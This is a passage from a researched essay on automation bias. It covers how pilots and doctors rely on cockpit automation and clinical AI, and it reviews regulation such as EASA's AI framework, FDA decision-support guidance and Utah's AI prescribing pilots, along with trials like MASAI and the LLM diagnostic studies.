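The original ground proximity warning system measured the aircraft's height above the ground directly beneath it, so it could give little warning of a steep mountain ahead. At Cali, the crew had about 13 seconds. In the late 1990s, airlines began to install systems that compare the aircraft's position with a stored terrain map and can give up to about a minute's warning. These systems also show high ground in colour on the cockpit map.

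The map lets a crew notice that the programmed route leads towards a mountain while there is still time to think, which the Cali crew's display did not allow. The warning can save even a crew that has checked nothing. Crashes of airliners into high ground have become rare, very probably in large part because of the new systems. But a crew saved by the warning may have relied on the computer just as heavily as the crew at Cali did.

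Pilots can also reject the warning. In 2012 a Sukhoi Superjet on a demonstration flight in Indonesia was heading for Mount Salak when its terrain alarm sounded. The captain apparently thought the terrain data was faulty and switched the alarm off. The plane hit the mountain, killing all 45 people aboard. False GPS signals have since made this problem harder, because they can trigger terrain alarms on aircraft flying far above the ground.

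Some display changes are simple. After the Strasbourg crash, Airbus made the display show descent rates with four digits, so pilots can now tell a descent rate from an angle without remembering the mode. Other cockpits draw a box around the mode's name for several seconds after the mode changes.

A box helps only if the pilot looks at it and understands it. In a 2007 study, Nadine Sarter, Randall Mumaw and Christopher Wickens tracked the eyes of 20 experienced pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. The pilots watched speed, height and other basic flight information much more than the mode display. They often missed automatic mode changes, and sometimes looked at the display without working out what the new mode would do. The four-digit descent rate is probably the better remedy, because it puts the information in the number the pilot is already reading.

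Checks on takeoff figures are more relevant to automation bias. Newer Airbus aircraft can alert the crew if the entered speeds are too low for the aircraft's weight, or if the runway looks too short for the chosen engine power. Either check could have exposed the laptop's error at Melbourne, because the flight management system had the correct weight.

Airbus has also developed an alert for weak acceleration during the takeoff run, but it might not have worked in the Melbourne accident. If the computer predicts the acceleration from the correct weight and the engine power that the crew selected, the aircraft will accelerate as predicted, but too slowly for that runway. The alert is more useful when the aircraft is heavier than the weight entered in its own computer. Whether a check catches an error therefore depends on where the wrong number was entered.

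### Designing for the errors crews will make

The FAA's 1996 review had found similar weaknesses across manufacturers, which suggested that regulators needed a general rule as well as individual fixes. Europe adopted one in 2007 and the United States in 2013, both numbered 25.1302. The rule requires cockpit equipment to behave predictably and to show pilots the effects of their actions. As far as practicable, the equipment must also help crews manage the errors designers can reasonably expect them to make.

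The requirement shifts some of the responsibility from pilots to manufacturers, who can no longer answer every foreseeable mistake by telling crews to be careful. But a design can meet much of the requirement and still fail in use. At Cali, the flight management system showed the wrong turn before the pilot confirmed it, but the hurried crew missed it.

The rule also changes the fleet slowly, because it mainly affects new designs and airliners stay in service for decades. Regulators often let manufacturers certify new versions of old aircraft partly under older standards. In 2022 the US Congress allowed Boeing to seek approval for further versions of the 737 MAX without the modern crew alerting system that an earlier law would have required. One argument for the exemption was that pilots who switch between versions need similar cockpits. This is a fair safety concern, though the argument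 also served Boeing's interests.

I know of no study comparing how often crews follow wrong advice in cockpits designed before and after the rule. Such a comparison would be difficult because newer aircraft also have better sensors and more reliable computers.

### When pilots should obey the computer

For collision warnings, regulators did the opposite and told pilots to rely more on the computer. In 2003, the year after the Überlingen collision, the International Civil Aviation Organization clarified that pilots must follow a command from the collision avoidance system (TCAS) even if a controller tells them to do something else. The only exception is if following the command would endanger the aircraft. Once a crew reports such a command, the controller must not try to change the aircraft's path until the conflict is over.

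This makes sense because checking would achieve little. Pilots have seconds to respond, and they may not be able to tell by looking out of the window whether to climb or descend. The controller's radar picture is less current than the TCAS data, and the controller can't see the commands the two systems have coordinated. If one crew delays to verify its command while the other obeys, the delay can cause the collision.

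An engine-fire message is different because pilots have other indicators and can usually spare a few seconds to check them. An airline that taught crews to treat every alert like a TCAS command would encourage the error that pilots made in the 1998 experiment. It would do better to teach them which alerts to obey at once and which to confirm first.

Airbus has also developed an autopilot that can fly the TCAS manoeuvre itself. That removes the risk that a startled pilot will respond late or in the wrong direction, though the pilot still has to notice if the autopilot fails to fly the manoeuvre.

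### How far may the computer overrule the pilot?

Airbus and Boeing differ on whether pilots can override the flight computers' limits. On Airbus airliners since the A320, which entered service in 1988, computers normally stop the pilot from banking too steeply or raising the nose so far that the wings stall. Boeing's 777 and 787 discourage the same manoeuvres by making the controls heavier, but a pilot who uses enough force can exceed the limits. Boeing has long described the pilot as the final authority, though its 737 MAX software did not fit that principle well.

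Each approach protects against a different failure. A firm limit helps when the pilot is wrong and the data is right, but does harm when the pilot is right and the data is wrong. When birds disabled both engines of an A320 over New York in 2009, the computer's limits helped keep the aircraft from stalling as the captain landed it on the Hudson River. The year before, an Airbus A330 flying near Western Australia twice pitched down suddenly because its computers acted on false sensor data. The captain's first attempts to raise the nose had no effect, and more than 100 people were injured.

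Accident rates can't easily show which company is right, because fatal accidents are too few and the two manufacturers' aircraft differ in age, routes and operators as well as design philosophy. The disagreement is also mostly about control rather than advice, so it has less to do with automation bias than people sometimes suppose. It could still affect reliance indirectly. A pilot who has spent years in an aircraft that resists stalling may be less prepared when a rare fault removes that protection, as happened on Air France 447.

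Most Boeing airliners also give the crew more to see and feel than Airbus airliners do, which is probably an advantage. The two pilots' control columns move together, and the throttle levers move when the computer changes engine power. Airbus pilots have separate sidesticks, and their throttle levers stay still. On the Boeing 737 at Amsterdam, however, the levers moved back to idle and three pilots failed to realise in time what that meant.

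Airbus's fault display, ECAM, lists the steps to take and so works partly as a command display. In 2010 an engine burst on a Qantas A380 soon after takeoff from Singapore, damaging many systems and producing a large number of messages. Some of the listed steps were to transfer fuel between tanks, but the pilots declined because they weren't sure the fuel system was intact. There were five pilots in the cockpit, and they spent most of an hour working through the messages, which is far more help and time than most crews would have. So a list of commands does not make people stop thinking, at least when they can see that the aircraft is in a state its designers probably didn't plan for.

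### Rules for AI in the cockpit

Machine learning makes some of these problems harder because its designers may not be able to describe in advance how it will behave. *EASA's Approach to Artificial Intelligence in Aviation* (2026) warns that people may trust such systems too much or too little, and that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough. Smith, McCoy and Layton reached the same conclusion in 1997 from their flight-planning experiments.

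EASA classifies aviation AI by how much authority it has. Level 1 systems help people gather information, analyse it or decide, for example by recommending an airport to a pilot. Level 2 systems make decisions or take actions under human oversight, such as changing course by themselves. Level 3 covers automated operations in which people intervene little or not at all.

EASA published its first detailed proposal in November 2025, a set of specifications that it says responds to the European Union's AI Act and should maintain the current level of safety. It was still a proposal in September 2026. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that public comments had closed in March and that the agency had yet to respond to them. A second proposal will apply the general standards to particular parts of aviation. In June 2026, EASA released draft guidance that extends to Level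 3 and to systems that learn by trial and error.

EASA wants users to have enough information to understand a system's purpose, limits, assumptions and outputs. The level of detail should suit the situation, because a pilot with ten seconds to act can't read a page of reasons. EASA also expects the person overseeing the system to have a workable role, including training, alerts and a way to override the system and recover. Regulators should ask whether that role is realistic when things go wrong. EASA slides from November 2025 show that the agency had moved over-reliance from its ethics objectives to its human-factors requirements, where engineers are more likely to treat it as something to test.

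These demands are sensible, but an explanation is not independent evidence. If an AI recommends an airport because of outdated weather data, its explanation will probably cite the same data and sound convincing. The pilot needs a separate source to check it against, such as a fresh weather report.

Another part of EASA's approach depends heavily on people checking properly. Organisations may not have to formally demonstrate that an AI tool is dependable ("qualify" it) if someone fully and independently verifies its output. This saves effort if the verification is real, but the wrong weight at Melbourne got past every check. A regulator that accepts verification as a substitute for a dependable tool should want evidence that people catch planted errors, as well as a procedure that tells them to check.

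Companies are already trying out cockpit aids. Ryan reports that EASA showcased ten AI systems, chosen from 50 entries, at a conference in Cologne in September 2026. One of them, Kairós Aeroespacial's FOR-DEC AI, helps crews organise information, compare options and identify uncertainty. It is named after a decision-making method that many pilots learn: facts, options, risks and benefits, decision, execution, check. Kairós says that the pilot still makes the decisions and can trace the system's reasoning.

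The ability to identify uncertainty is promising, since the 1994 flight planner lacked it. But the pilots in that experiment were also free to decide for themselves, and some still chose the poor route. The conference's attendees voted on which systems should win medals, but the vote didn't test whether crews notice a bad option. A better evaluation would leave an important fact out of the system's data, as Zhang and colleagues did with the traffic at Hanover, and compare crews with and without the aid.

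Speakers at EASA's 2025 conference described Boeing's work on a system that taxis an aircraft automatically and Lufthansa's on a troubleshooting assistant built on a large language model. Collins and Honeywell presented digital assistants, with Honeywell's intended to reduce workload. Lower workload could help pilots monitor, as the 1993 experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues suggests. But airlines could also respond by giving pilots other work or asking whether they need two pilots.

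Pilots' organisations warn that relying on AI uncritically could weaken pilots' awareness and decision-making, but they accept that it may help when workload is high (African Pilot, 2026).

### Flying with one pilot in cruise

Aircraft manufacturers have proposed letting one pilot sleep during cruise on long flights while the other flies alone, so airlines would need fewer pilots. EASA commissioned a study of whether this could be as safe as keeping two pilots at the controls. *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) concluded that equal safety "can currently not be demonstrated", but it did not show that the idea is unsafe. The researchers couldn't estimate how well some of the systems meant to support the crew would work, because manufacturers had not given them the details.

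The plans have slowed. In January 2025 EASA had already postponed its decision on reduced crews from 2027 to 2030 (Goytia, 2025, *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030*). After the study, the agency turned to a "smart cockpit" that would reduce pilots' workload (AIN, 2025, *EASA Pauses Its Single Pilot Operations Research*). In *Single-Pilot Operations Run Out Of Steam In Europe*, Dubois expects that projects such as Airbus's DragonFly, which explores advanced cockpit automation, may remain at the research stage for some years.

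IFALPA, the international federation of airline pilots' associations, goes further than Rutten and colleagues, arguing that automation cannot make up for a missing pilot without compromising safety. Its members have expertise, but their jobs are also at stake. Manufacturers have a financial interest too, because they sell the aircraft.

Removing the second pilot would weaken protection against automation bias mainly by ending the cross-check between pilots. Rutten and colleagues found no technical or procedural substitute for it. A computer could check some predictable tasks, but the pilot would have to check the rest of their own work, and people easily repeat their own mistakes. It is harder to say how much protection would be lost, because pairs did no better than individuals in Skitka's experiment and crews often skip cross-checks on ordinary flights. The second pilot may therefore catch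 fewer computer errors than the rules assume, but that is a reason to improve the cross-check before removing it.

A second pilot also notices when the first one is ill. In a simulation that the study cites, this took 90 seconds on average. The sensors that might replace the second pilot are not yet as accurate, and they would have particular trouble in cruise, when a healthy pilot may do nothing for long periods.

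The version the researchers tested would leave one pilot alone for up to two and a half hours, far longer than the half hour that Bainbridge gave as the limit for close attention. If something went wrong, the sleeping pilot could need up to 35 minutes to become fully alert. Simulator crews struggled to work together again after an interrupted rest, partly because the returning pilot had been out of touch with the flight for so long. That pilot would have to learn what was happening from the displays and from a colleague who had been relying on them alone.

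## Has medicine met the same errors and used the same remedies?

Doctors make omission and commission errors much as pilots do, and experience protects them only partly. In experiments, specialists overlooked cancers that a computer had left unmarked, and physicians reasoned less well about fictional patients when a chatbot's advice contained errors. Yet in a Swedish trial of more than 100,000 women, screening with AI detected more cancers than screening without it. Medicine has versions of several airline safeguards, but doctors rarely have to practise with an AI that fails, and software approval and medical licensing are mostly separate.

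### How the idea reached medicine

Some of the earliest medical evidence comes from studies of programs that marked suspicious areas on mammograms (breast X-rays). Alberdi and colleagues (2004) gave 20 specialist readers 60 sets of mammograms with the computer's marks, and 19 others the same mammograms without them. Half the sets showed cancer, and the researchers included an unusually large number of cancers that the computer had got wrong. When the computer had left a cancer unmarked, readers without its help detected it 46 percent of the time, compared with only 21 percent for readers with its help.

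These look like omission errors, and the comparison group's results show that the cancers were not simply too hard to see. The marks were meant to draw attention to things a reader might have missed, not to offer reassurance about unmarked images. Some readers seem to have been reassured anyway, much as airline crews came to treat a backup alarm as their main one.

Goddard and colleagues (2012) reviewed 74 studies of automation bias from several fields, with a focus on healthcare. When a decision aid's advice was wrong, people who had the aid were 26 percent more likely to decide wrongly than people who did not. This is a much smaller increase than the sixfold one among the pilots diverting to Hanover, but a ratio depends on how often people err without help. Alberdi and colleagues' readers missed 79 percent of the cancers the aid had failed to mark, compared with 54 percent when they read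 without it. That ratio is less than 1.5, yet the aid was associated with 25 extra misses in every 100.

Doctors make such errors with real patients too. *Black Box Warning*, a paper on AI advice about infectious diseases, cites a study of heart tracings that a computer had wrongly labelled as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong label in a quarter of cases, and 10 percent led to unnecessary drugs for heart rhythm or blood clotting. The paper also cites an experiment in which false alerts from prescribing software increased prescribing errors overall.

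### Does experience protect doctors?

In 2023, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. The radiologists believed a new AI product was suggesting a rating for each mammogram, but the researchers had made up the suggestions. The first ten were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. The table gives the share of mammograms the radiologists rated incorrectly, calculated from the accuracy figures in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning.

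| Radiologists' experience | Errors when the suggestion was right | Errors when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 20.3% | 80.2% |
| Moderately experienced | 18.7% | 75.2% |
| Very experienced | 17.7% | 54.5% |

Experience helped a lot when the suggestion was wrong, though it made little difference when the suggestion was right. Even the most experienced group misread more than half of the wrongly labelled mammograms. The radiologists also departed from nearly a fifth of the correct suggestions, so they were not accepting everything.

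The gap between the columns overstates the harm from bad advice, because both columns show readings made with a suggestion. Part of the gap may come from good advice lowering the figures in the first column. After the first ten cases, the AI was wrong 30 percent of the time, which is probably far more often than a hospital would tolerate.

Experience helped more in a 2025 study of brain scans, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. Nine readers looked at 20 scans with and without an AI that searched for aneurysms, which are bulges in blood vessels. On scans where the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers rated the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI, but in only seven with it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both times. Each group apparently had just three readers, so one unusually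 stubborn or suggestible person could have changed the result.

By contrast, the more experienced airline pilots in Mosier and colleagues' 1998 experiment missed more of the computer's failures. The difference may arise because a radiologist's experience is largely in judging images, the skill needed to catch the AI's mistakes, while much of an airline pilot's experience is of warning systems that turned out to be right. If so, experience may protect radiologists who train with AI from the start less than it protects today's specialists.

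AI can also make doctors more certain without making them more accurate. In a 2026 study, *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology trainees could revise their ratings after seeing the AI's output. They gave varied reasons for changing a rating, including that the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason was that they trusted the AI more than their first judgement.

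The timing of advice may matter more in mammography than it appeared to in the military planning experiment with Weasel. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* compared people who saw the computer's marks from the start with people who searched each mammogram first, then saw the marks and could change their answer. Those who searched first missed fewer cancers overall and raised no more false alarms. But they missed 11 percent of the cancers that the computer had marked correctly, compared with 6 percent for people who saw the marks from the start. Searching first therefore makes most sense when the aid misses a fair number of cancers.

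### Wrong advice from a chatbot

A language model can suggest a diagnosis for almost any patient and explain it fluently. Doctors might trust that diagnosis more than a mark on an image because it sounds confident, though *Augmentation or erosion?* found no study that had tested this directly.

A 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested how incorrect AI advice affects physicians' diagnoses. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictional patients and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. About 70 percent of participants in both groups consulted the chatbot, according to NEJM Clinician.

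Three doctors scored the answers for reasoning as well as the final diagnosis, without knowing which group each physician was in. Physicians given sound advice averaged 84.9 percent, and those given flawed advice averaged 73.3 percent. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 8 to 20.

The average understates the effect of the flawed advice because it includes three cases in which everyone received sound advice. Physicians given only sound advice put the right diagnosis first 90.5 percent of the time, and those given some flawed advice did so 76.1 percent of the time. If the second group did just as well on its three sound cases, it must have been right about 62 percent of the time on the flawed ones, because 62 and 90.5 average roughly 76. On that estimate, the planted errors did substantial harm, raising the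 rate of wrong diagnoses from about 10 to 38 percent, though most answers were still right.

The physicians in the trial were still susceptible to automation bias after a substantial course in AI that included how to criticise it. That fits the airline evidence, in which explaining the bias to pilots brought no measurable benefit. The trial can't show whether the physicians would have done better without a chatbot, since both groups had one.

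Doctors can also make too little use of good advice. In an earlier American trial, a language model working alone scored 16 percentage points higher than physicians using conventional references, but giving physicians the model did not significantly improve their reasoning. Training doctors to be suspicious of AI in general could therefore make them perform worse.

Physicians need a way to tell good advice from bad, and a trial posted in June 2026 tested one. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained planted errors. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, along with a numerical rating and a coloured traffic light for each recommendation. The rating was the average verdict of three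 language models from different families. Physicians who saw these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95 percent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

The traffic light resembles the confidence display that reduced stalls in McGuirl and Sarter's icing experiment, but its rating came from other models, so ChatGPT's confidence in its own mistake could not inflate it. However, the researchers had inserted the errors themselves, which probably made them easy for the other models to detect. Language models learn from much of the same text, so on a rare disease all four might make the same mistake and the doctor would see a green light. The trial also combined the traffic light with the general accuracy figure, so we can't tell which one helped. The evidence from pilots suggests the light was more likely to help, because it varies from case to case.

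### Do doctors lose skill when they use AI?

The best-known evidence of deskilling in medicine comes from colonoscopy. The doctor guides a camera through the bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. AI can highlight possible adenomas on the screen. To find out how well doctors used to this help did without it, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI before and after four Polish centres introduced it.

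Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of the earlier procedures and 22.4 percent of the later ones, a drop of 6 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5, according to HMP Global Learning Network). Differences in the patients' age and sex don't explain the drop. The raw figures imply that the odds of finding an adenoma fell by about 27 percent, and the fall was 31 percent after the researchers adjusted for age and sex.

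Romańczyk told Fortune (2025) that the result surprised him and speculated that over-reliance on AI was partly responsible. But nobody had randomly assigned doctors to use AI, and other things may have changed at the same time. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), warned against concluding that AI alone caused the drop. A busier schedule, for example, could make doctors less thorough even if they had never used AI.

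By contrast, Okumura and colleagues followed doctors using similar software, and the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls their result a reassuring sign that doctors learn from the software. Both findings could be true in different hospitals. A doctor who tries to find each adenoma before the software highlights it may improve with practice, while one who waits for the highlight may not.

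Even if the Polish drop is real, it may reflect a change of habit more than a loss of ability. Doctors who have come to expect a highlight may search less actively when it is missing, and might recover quickly once warned. To find out, researchers could randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI for several months, then test everyone without it twice, a few weeks apart.

Deskilling matters here because it makes doctors less able to catch the computer's mistakes. A doctor who can no longer find adenomas unaided will have trouble noticing one that the AI has missed. In the Polish study, though, the researchers compared procedures done without AI, so the lower detection rate was not itself automation bias.

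### A trial in which AI improved screening

An aid can cause new errors and still improve care. Suppose a program marks 90 of every 100 breast cancers. Without it, readers find 75 percent of those 90 and, as in Alberdi and colleagues' experiment, 46 percent of the other 10, or about 72 in total. With it, they find 85 percent of the 90 but only 21 percent of the 10, or about 79 in total. The program helps more women than it harms, but readers are less likely to find the cancers it misses than if they had worked without it.

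The Swedish MASAI trial is the best test of the overall effect. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to ordinary screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with AI. The AI gave each mammogram a risk score that determined whether one or two radiologists read it. The AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, reported the final results. They counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening or within two years. These include cancers that the radiologists overlooked, so harm from automation bias should appear among them.

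| Result | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening detected | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists also had 44 percent less reading to do, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. The university's headline claim of "fewer missed cancer cases" goes a little too far, because the difference in interval cancers could easily be chance (p = 0.41). The researchers set out to show that AI would not raise the rate by more than 20 percent, and the data rule out an increase of more than about 18 percent. This is good evidence against serious harm but weaker evidence that AI reduces interval cancers.

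The improvement in detection was statistically significant. The figures in the table work out to about 338 cancers detected by screening with AI and 262 without, a difference of 76, while interval cancers fell by only 11. Some of the other additional cancers may have been slow-growing ones that a later screening would have found, though finding them early could still help. Others might never have caused illness, in which case detecting them exposed women to unnecessary treatment.

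MASAI did not measure automation bias directly. Some radiologists may well have missed a cancer because the AI gave it a low score, but any such errors were not common enough to cancel the benefit. The way the trial used AI probably helped, because it kept two readers only for the mammograms most likely to show cancer and so focused the radiologists' attention where a missed cancer was most likely.

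### Which airline safeguards does medicine have?

Simulator practice is common in medicine, and anaesthetists have rehearsed emergencies on mannequins for decades, partly in imitation of pilots. But few doctors rehearse what to do when a trusted program overlooks a tumour or recommends the wrong drug. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a step in that direction, a trial exercise in which second-year medical students attended a lecture on AI's limits and then worked through a diagnosis with a chatbot built into a web application. Bahner and colleagues' experiments suggest that such exercises should include both problems the AI misses and diagnoses it gets wrong.

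Airline pilots also return to the simulator regularly for tests, and an examiner can ground a pilot who fails. Many medical specialists have to keep up their certification, but mostly by studying and answering questions, which tests their knowledge more than their performance at work. Breast screening in Britain comes closer to the airline model, because its readers regularly rate sets of mammograms with known answers in a scheme called PERFORMS. A similar test could include wrong AI suggestions, and a second set without AI would reveal any loss of skill. Many colonoscopy units already track how often each doctor finds adenomas, so they could more simply switch the AI off for a random sample of procedures and compare detection rates, if they judged that fair to the patients.

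Of aviation's safeguards, medicine has copied confidential reporting most directly. In 2000, the US Department of Veterans Affairs arranged for NASA to run a reporting system for its hospitals modelled on the airline one, and many health systems now have their own. Like NASA's airline system, these miss errors that nobody notices, since a radiologist who never learns that the AI missed a cancer can't report it. Hospitals could find some of these errors by keeping the AI's output and checking it whenever a patient is later diagnosed with cancer. This would resemble the way airlines analyse recorded flight data, although flight data is available the same day and a cancer may take years to appear.

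Medicine has many standard cross-checks. Pharmacists review prescriptions, surgical teams go through a checklist before the first incision, and in much of Europe two radiologists read every mammogram. AI could strengthen these checks or replace them. In the MASAI trial, AI replaced the second reader for most women, with good results. No one has shown comparable results for replacing the second pilot. A hospital that used a weaker program, or let the AI's score influence both readers, might not do as well as MASAI.

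Medicine lags furthest behind aviation in certifying the person and the machine together. An airline pilot must qualify on each type of large aircraft, and regulators require manufacturers to design cockpits for the errors crews can be expected to make. In medicine, one authority usually approves the software and another licenses the doctor, who may start using a new program after a short demonstration. Approving them separately doesn't ensure that they will work well together. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a joint statement by five radiology societies, notes that recent studies question the assumption that each will catch the other's mistakes. Trials like MASAI test the combination, but only for the doctors and software in the trial.

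### What the FDA expects of decision aids

In 2016 the US Congress exempted some decision-support software for health professionals from the rules for medical devices. Among other conditions, the software must not analyse medical images, and professionals must be able to review the basis of its recommendations themselves, so that they do not rely mainly on the software.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains how it interprets these conditions in guidance it revised in January 2026. It defines automation bias broadly, as a tendency to rely too much on automated suggestions, and divides the resulting errors into commission and omission, as Skitka did. The FDA says the bias increases in urgent situations because people lack time to consider other information, so software for critical, time-sensitive decisions doesn't qualify for the exemption. A program that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening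 reaction to infection, is therefore still regulated as a device.

For software that does qualify, the FDA recommends that developers describe in plain language how they built and tested it, what data it needs and which patients it suits. The FDA also recommends that the output flag missing or unexpected patient data. These warnings are probably the most useful information during a consultation, because they can give the doctor a reason to doubt the particular recommendation.

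The law firm Cooley, in *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), objects that the FDA still cites only a 2004 aerospace conference paper to support its concern about automation bias. That criticism is fair, but medical experiments since then mostly support the concern. They give less support to the idea that having time to check solves the problem. The physicians in Pakistan, for example, had more than 12 minutes for each case.

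The 2026 revision also relaxed a rule in the 2022 guidance that software generally had to offer more than one option to avoid regulation as a device. The FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. This spares doctors from reading bad options added only to fill out a list. But a brittle program may offer one option because it failed to find the others, and the doctor then has no alternatives on the screen to compare it with.

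### Checking a sample in Utah

Utah has gone further and let AI prescribe some drugs without a doctor approving each prescription. In October 2026, it authorised a pilot in which Nolla Health's AI writes initial prescriptions for acne from a short list of skin treatments. Doctors' oversight decreases in three stages, according to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026). A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions afterwards for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample.

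The company's contract with Utah, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Utah Department of Commerce, 2026), lasts 12 months and states that the arrangement is not an endorsement. The company may not use its terms of service to escape liability for harm that the AI's output causes, so it has a reason to keep looking for errors after the close review ends.

An earlier pilot with the company Doctronic covers renewals of 192 drugs for conditions such as diabetes and depression. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* describes physicians reviewing the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* instead describes a review of the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, then a random sample of about 10 percent. The difference matters because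 an AI could handle blood-pressure tablets well and antidepressants badly.

In an April 2026 letter, Utah's medical licensing board strongly recommended suspending the Doctronic pilot, according to Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program*. The Utah Department of Commerce stated in its reply a day later, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), that 11 of the board's 14 members had signed the letter.

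Reviewing in stages makes sense because having a doctor check every prescription indefinitely would save no time. But 100 reviews can easily miss rare errors. If physicians find no serious mistakes among 100 patients, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 percent. If they find none among 500, it could still be as high as about 0.6 percent, which may be acceptable for acne creams but not for a drug that can cause dangerous bleeding.

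Sampling is also better at detecting a pattern than at protecting a particular patient. Suppose an AI handles 10,000 renewals a year and gets ten of them seriously wrong. A 10 percent random sample will include one of those errors on average, but about a third of the time it will include none. A reviewer who does find one may be too late to stop the patient taking the drug.

These figures assume that the reviewers catch every error they see. Physicians who approve one sensible prescription after another may start to skim. If they catch only half of the errors, a clean record over the first 100 patients is compatible with an error rate of about 6 percent. The state could measure how many errors they catch by adding some deliberately wrong prescriptions to the review queue and counting how many the physicians reject. Without such a test, the state couldn't tell whether a high approval rate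 meant that the AI was good or that the reviewers had stopped checking.

### Why doctors have a harder time checking

A pilot who accepts bad advice often discovers the mistake within minutes. The Emirates crew knew something was wrong before they left the runway. A radiologist who wrongly clears a mammogram may not find out for two years, and may never find out if the woman goes to another hospital. Even with good feedback, one radiologist could not tell from their own cases whether they were relying on the AI too much. At the rates in MASAI, a radiologist who reads mammograms from 5,000 women a year would later see about nine interval cancers without AI and eight with it.

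Pilots can also usually check automated advice against a fact, such as the aircraft's weight or whether an engine is on fire. A doctor who disagrees with an AI often can't tell at the time which of them is wrong. Two good radiologists can disagree about how suspicious a shadow looks, and the trial in Pakistan needed three doctors and a scoring guide to decide how well each physician had reasoned.

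This also makes automation bias harder to measure. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a 2026 simulation with trainees in breast imaging, counted an answer as automation bias if it matched the AI's wrong suggestion. That measure includes trainees who would have made the same mistake without the AI.

Patients vary more than aircraft do. Two Airbus A340s respond to the controls in much the same way, but two people with the same disease may differ in their symptoms, other illnesses and reactions to a drug. An AI that is accurate on average may be inaccurate for a group that was rare in its training data, and a doctor who sees few such patients will be slow to notice. A pilot's type rating has no obvious counterpart in medicine, because nobody can certify a doctor and a program on every type of patient.

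Doctors also have little spare time. Checking an AI's advice may mean reading old records, repeating a test or calling a colleague while other patients wait. Airlines can build a check into the procedure before takeoff and delay the flight until the crew finish it. If a hospital adds AI to save time and then fills that time with more patients, it takes away the time doctors need to check the AI's advice.

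Medicine has an important advantage over aviation in testing automated aids. Cancers, wrong prescriptions and missed adenomas are common enough that hospitals can randomly assign patients to care with or without an AI and see which group does better. Fatal airline accidents are so rare that no airline could run a trial to see whether a new cockpit aid prevents them.

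## How far do the lessons apply to other decisions made with AI?

People outside aviation and medicine also follow a computer's wrong advice, though not always more readily than they follow a person's. In experiments, Dutch civil servants gave an algorithm's advice no more weight than a human expert's. But people answering hard questions with a language model adopted its wrong suggestions more than half the time. The airline remedies apply best when users can check the advice against an independent source, which people working with AI often lack.

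### Officials and algorithms

In a 2023 paper, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc reported three experiments in the Netherlands on whether public decision-makers defer to algorithms. Participants judged teachers from a prediction of their performance and other evidence that conflicted with it. The researchers told some participants that an algorithm had made the prediction and others that a human expert had. Participants did not follow the algorithm more than the expert in any of the experiments, the last of which tested 1,345 civil servants.

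This is evidence against the idea that people find computers especially persuasive. It doesn't show that the officials weighed the evidence well, because someone who accepts any official-looking prediction would also treat both sources alike. To find out whether a prediction replaces people's own checking, researchers also need a group that receives no prediction, as in Skitka's monitoring experiment.

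In the second experiment, participants were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, whether the prediction came from the algorithm or the expert. The civil servants in the third experiment did not do this. They took part soon after a scandal in which the Dutch tax authority had wrongly accused thousands of parents of benefit fraud, partly because of an algorithm's risk scores. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suspect that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination.

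Dutch police officers were also selective when they tried a mock crime-prediction system. They trusted and followed recommendations that matched their professional intuition, according to the 2023 paper *‘Just like I thought’*. Officers who work this way will catch an AI's mistake if it strikes them as odd, but will miss one that agrees with a mistake of their own. The pilots at Melbourne similarly missed an incorrect takeoff weight that looked normal.

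### Identifying enemy aircraft

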